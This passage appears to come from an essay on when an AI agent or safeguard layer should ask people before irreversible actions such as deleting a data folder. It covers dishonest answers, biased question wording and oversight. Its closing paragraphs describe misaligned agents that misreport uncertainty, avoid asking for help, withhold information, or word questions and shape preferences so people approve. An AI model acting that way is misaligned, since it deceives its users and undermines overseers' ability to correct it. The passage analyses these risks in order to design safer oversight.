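More training data helps only with situations that somebody anticipated. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The robot can see that it should ask if it considers all three possibilities, but it has no reason to ask if it treats the vase as irrelevant.

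Language models can suggest possibilities that a designer left out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rely on this because nobody could list every intention a user might express in words. But the model's suggestions can still omit the intention that matters.

A designer could also reserve some probability for "something not on this list", and for `old_runs` the size of that reserve could decide the outcome. Deletion makes sense only if the risk is below 1 percent. A good check can bring it that low if the layer keeps 0.5 percent for unknown reasons why someone needs the data, but no check can if the layer always keeps 2 percent. The layer's information about the folder doesn't determine the right reserve, although a record of past surprises might help.

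An open question can reveal a possibility that the layer missed. If the layer asks Jonas "What would go wrong if this folder disappeared?", he can mention the mirror. But a method like that of Dong and colleagues can't put a value on this question, because it calculates the effect of a fixed set of answers. Designers may therefore need a separate rule, such as asking an open question before any unfamiliar, irreversible action.

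But recognizing unfamiliar situations is hard. In Plaut's tests with the video game where the coin had moved, one of the two best methods was to ask for help at random, with the same probability at every step. An agent stuck in the wrong place would eventually ask. Plaut notes that this worked only because going to the wrong place did no harm in the game. An agent that can do harm, for example by deleting the wrong folder, may do so before it asks.

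### Answers from people with a stake

The person who answers may also want a particular outcome. Neth notes that people sometimes lie about their preferences, even to themselves, and may mislead an agent for strategic reasons. Unlike a random mistake, a lie that serves someone's interest won't go away if the layer asks them again.

Suppose Petra wants the disk space and knows whether anyone needs the data in `old_runs`. She says so if nobody does, but if somebody does, there is a 10 percent chance that she hides it. If there is a 5 percent chance that somebody needs the data, her answer is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.45, compared with 0.95 for a completely honest answer. If the chance that she would hide the truth is 19 percent or more, her answer is worth nothing, because the layer should block the deletion even after she says "not needed".

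Jonas has the opposite incentive. He loses nothing if the folder is kept, so he might claim to need data that he doesn't. Suppose he does this half the time but always tells the truth when he does need the data. His answer is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, slightly more than Petra's, even though he lies far more often, because his lies only waste disk space and hers destroy data. When both know the answer, the layer should consider how much harm each person's lie would do as well as how likely it is. It should also give more weight to an answer that goes against the speaker's own interest, such as Petra admitting that someone needs the data.

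Some answers are easier to verify than others. If Petra says there is another copy, the layer can ask where it is and then look. If she says Jonas no longer wants the data, the layer has nothing to look at, so it should ask him.

Whoever words a question can influence the answer without saying anything false. Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a solution was correct, instead of just asking whether it was correct. This lowered the average estimate by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so the new wording changed the answers without making them more informative. Hossain and colleagues used different interfaces to show that people's answers also depend on what a question includes.

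Garber and colleagues show that even an agent with the same goals as the user can sometimes get a better result by giving the user less information, if the user doesn't consider why the agent is asking. Neth raises the possibility that a proposal also changes what the user wants. An agent whose success depends on satisfying people's preferences might then have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The user's approval could then be sincere but still a poor guide to what they would have wanted without the agent's influence.

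Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his methods to train agents to behave well, not to detect misaligned ones. A layer that guards against such agents should decide for itself when to ask and write its questions from facts it has checked. It also needs to have no preference about the reply. If its designers reward it for finishing tasks with few interruptions, it too will have an incentive to word questions so that people say yes.
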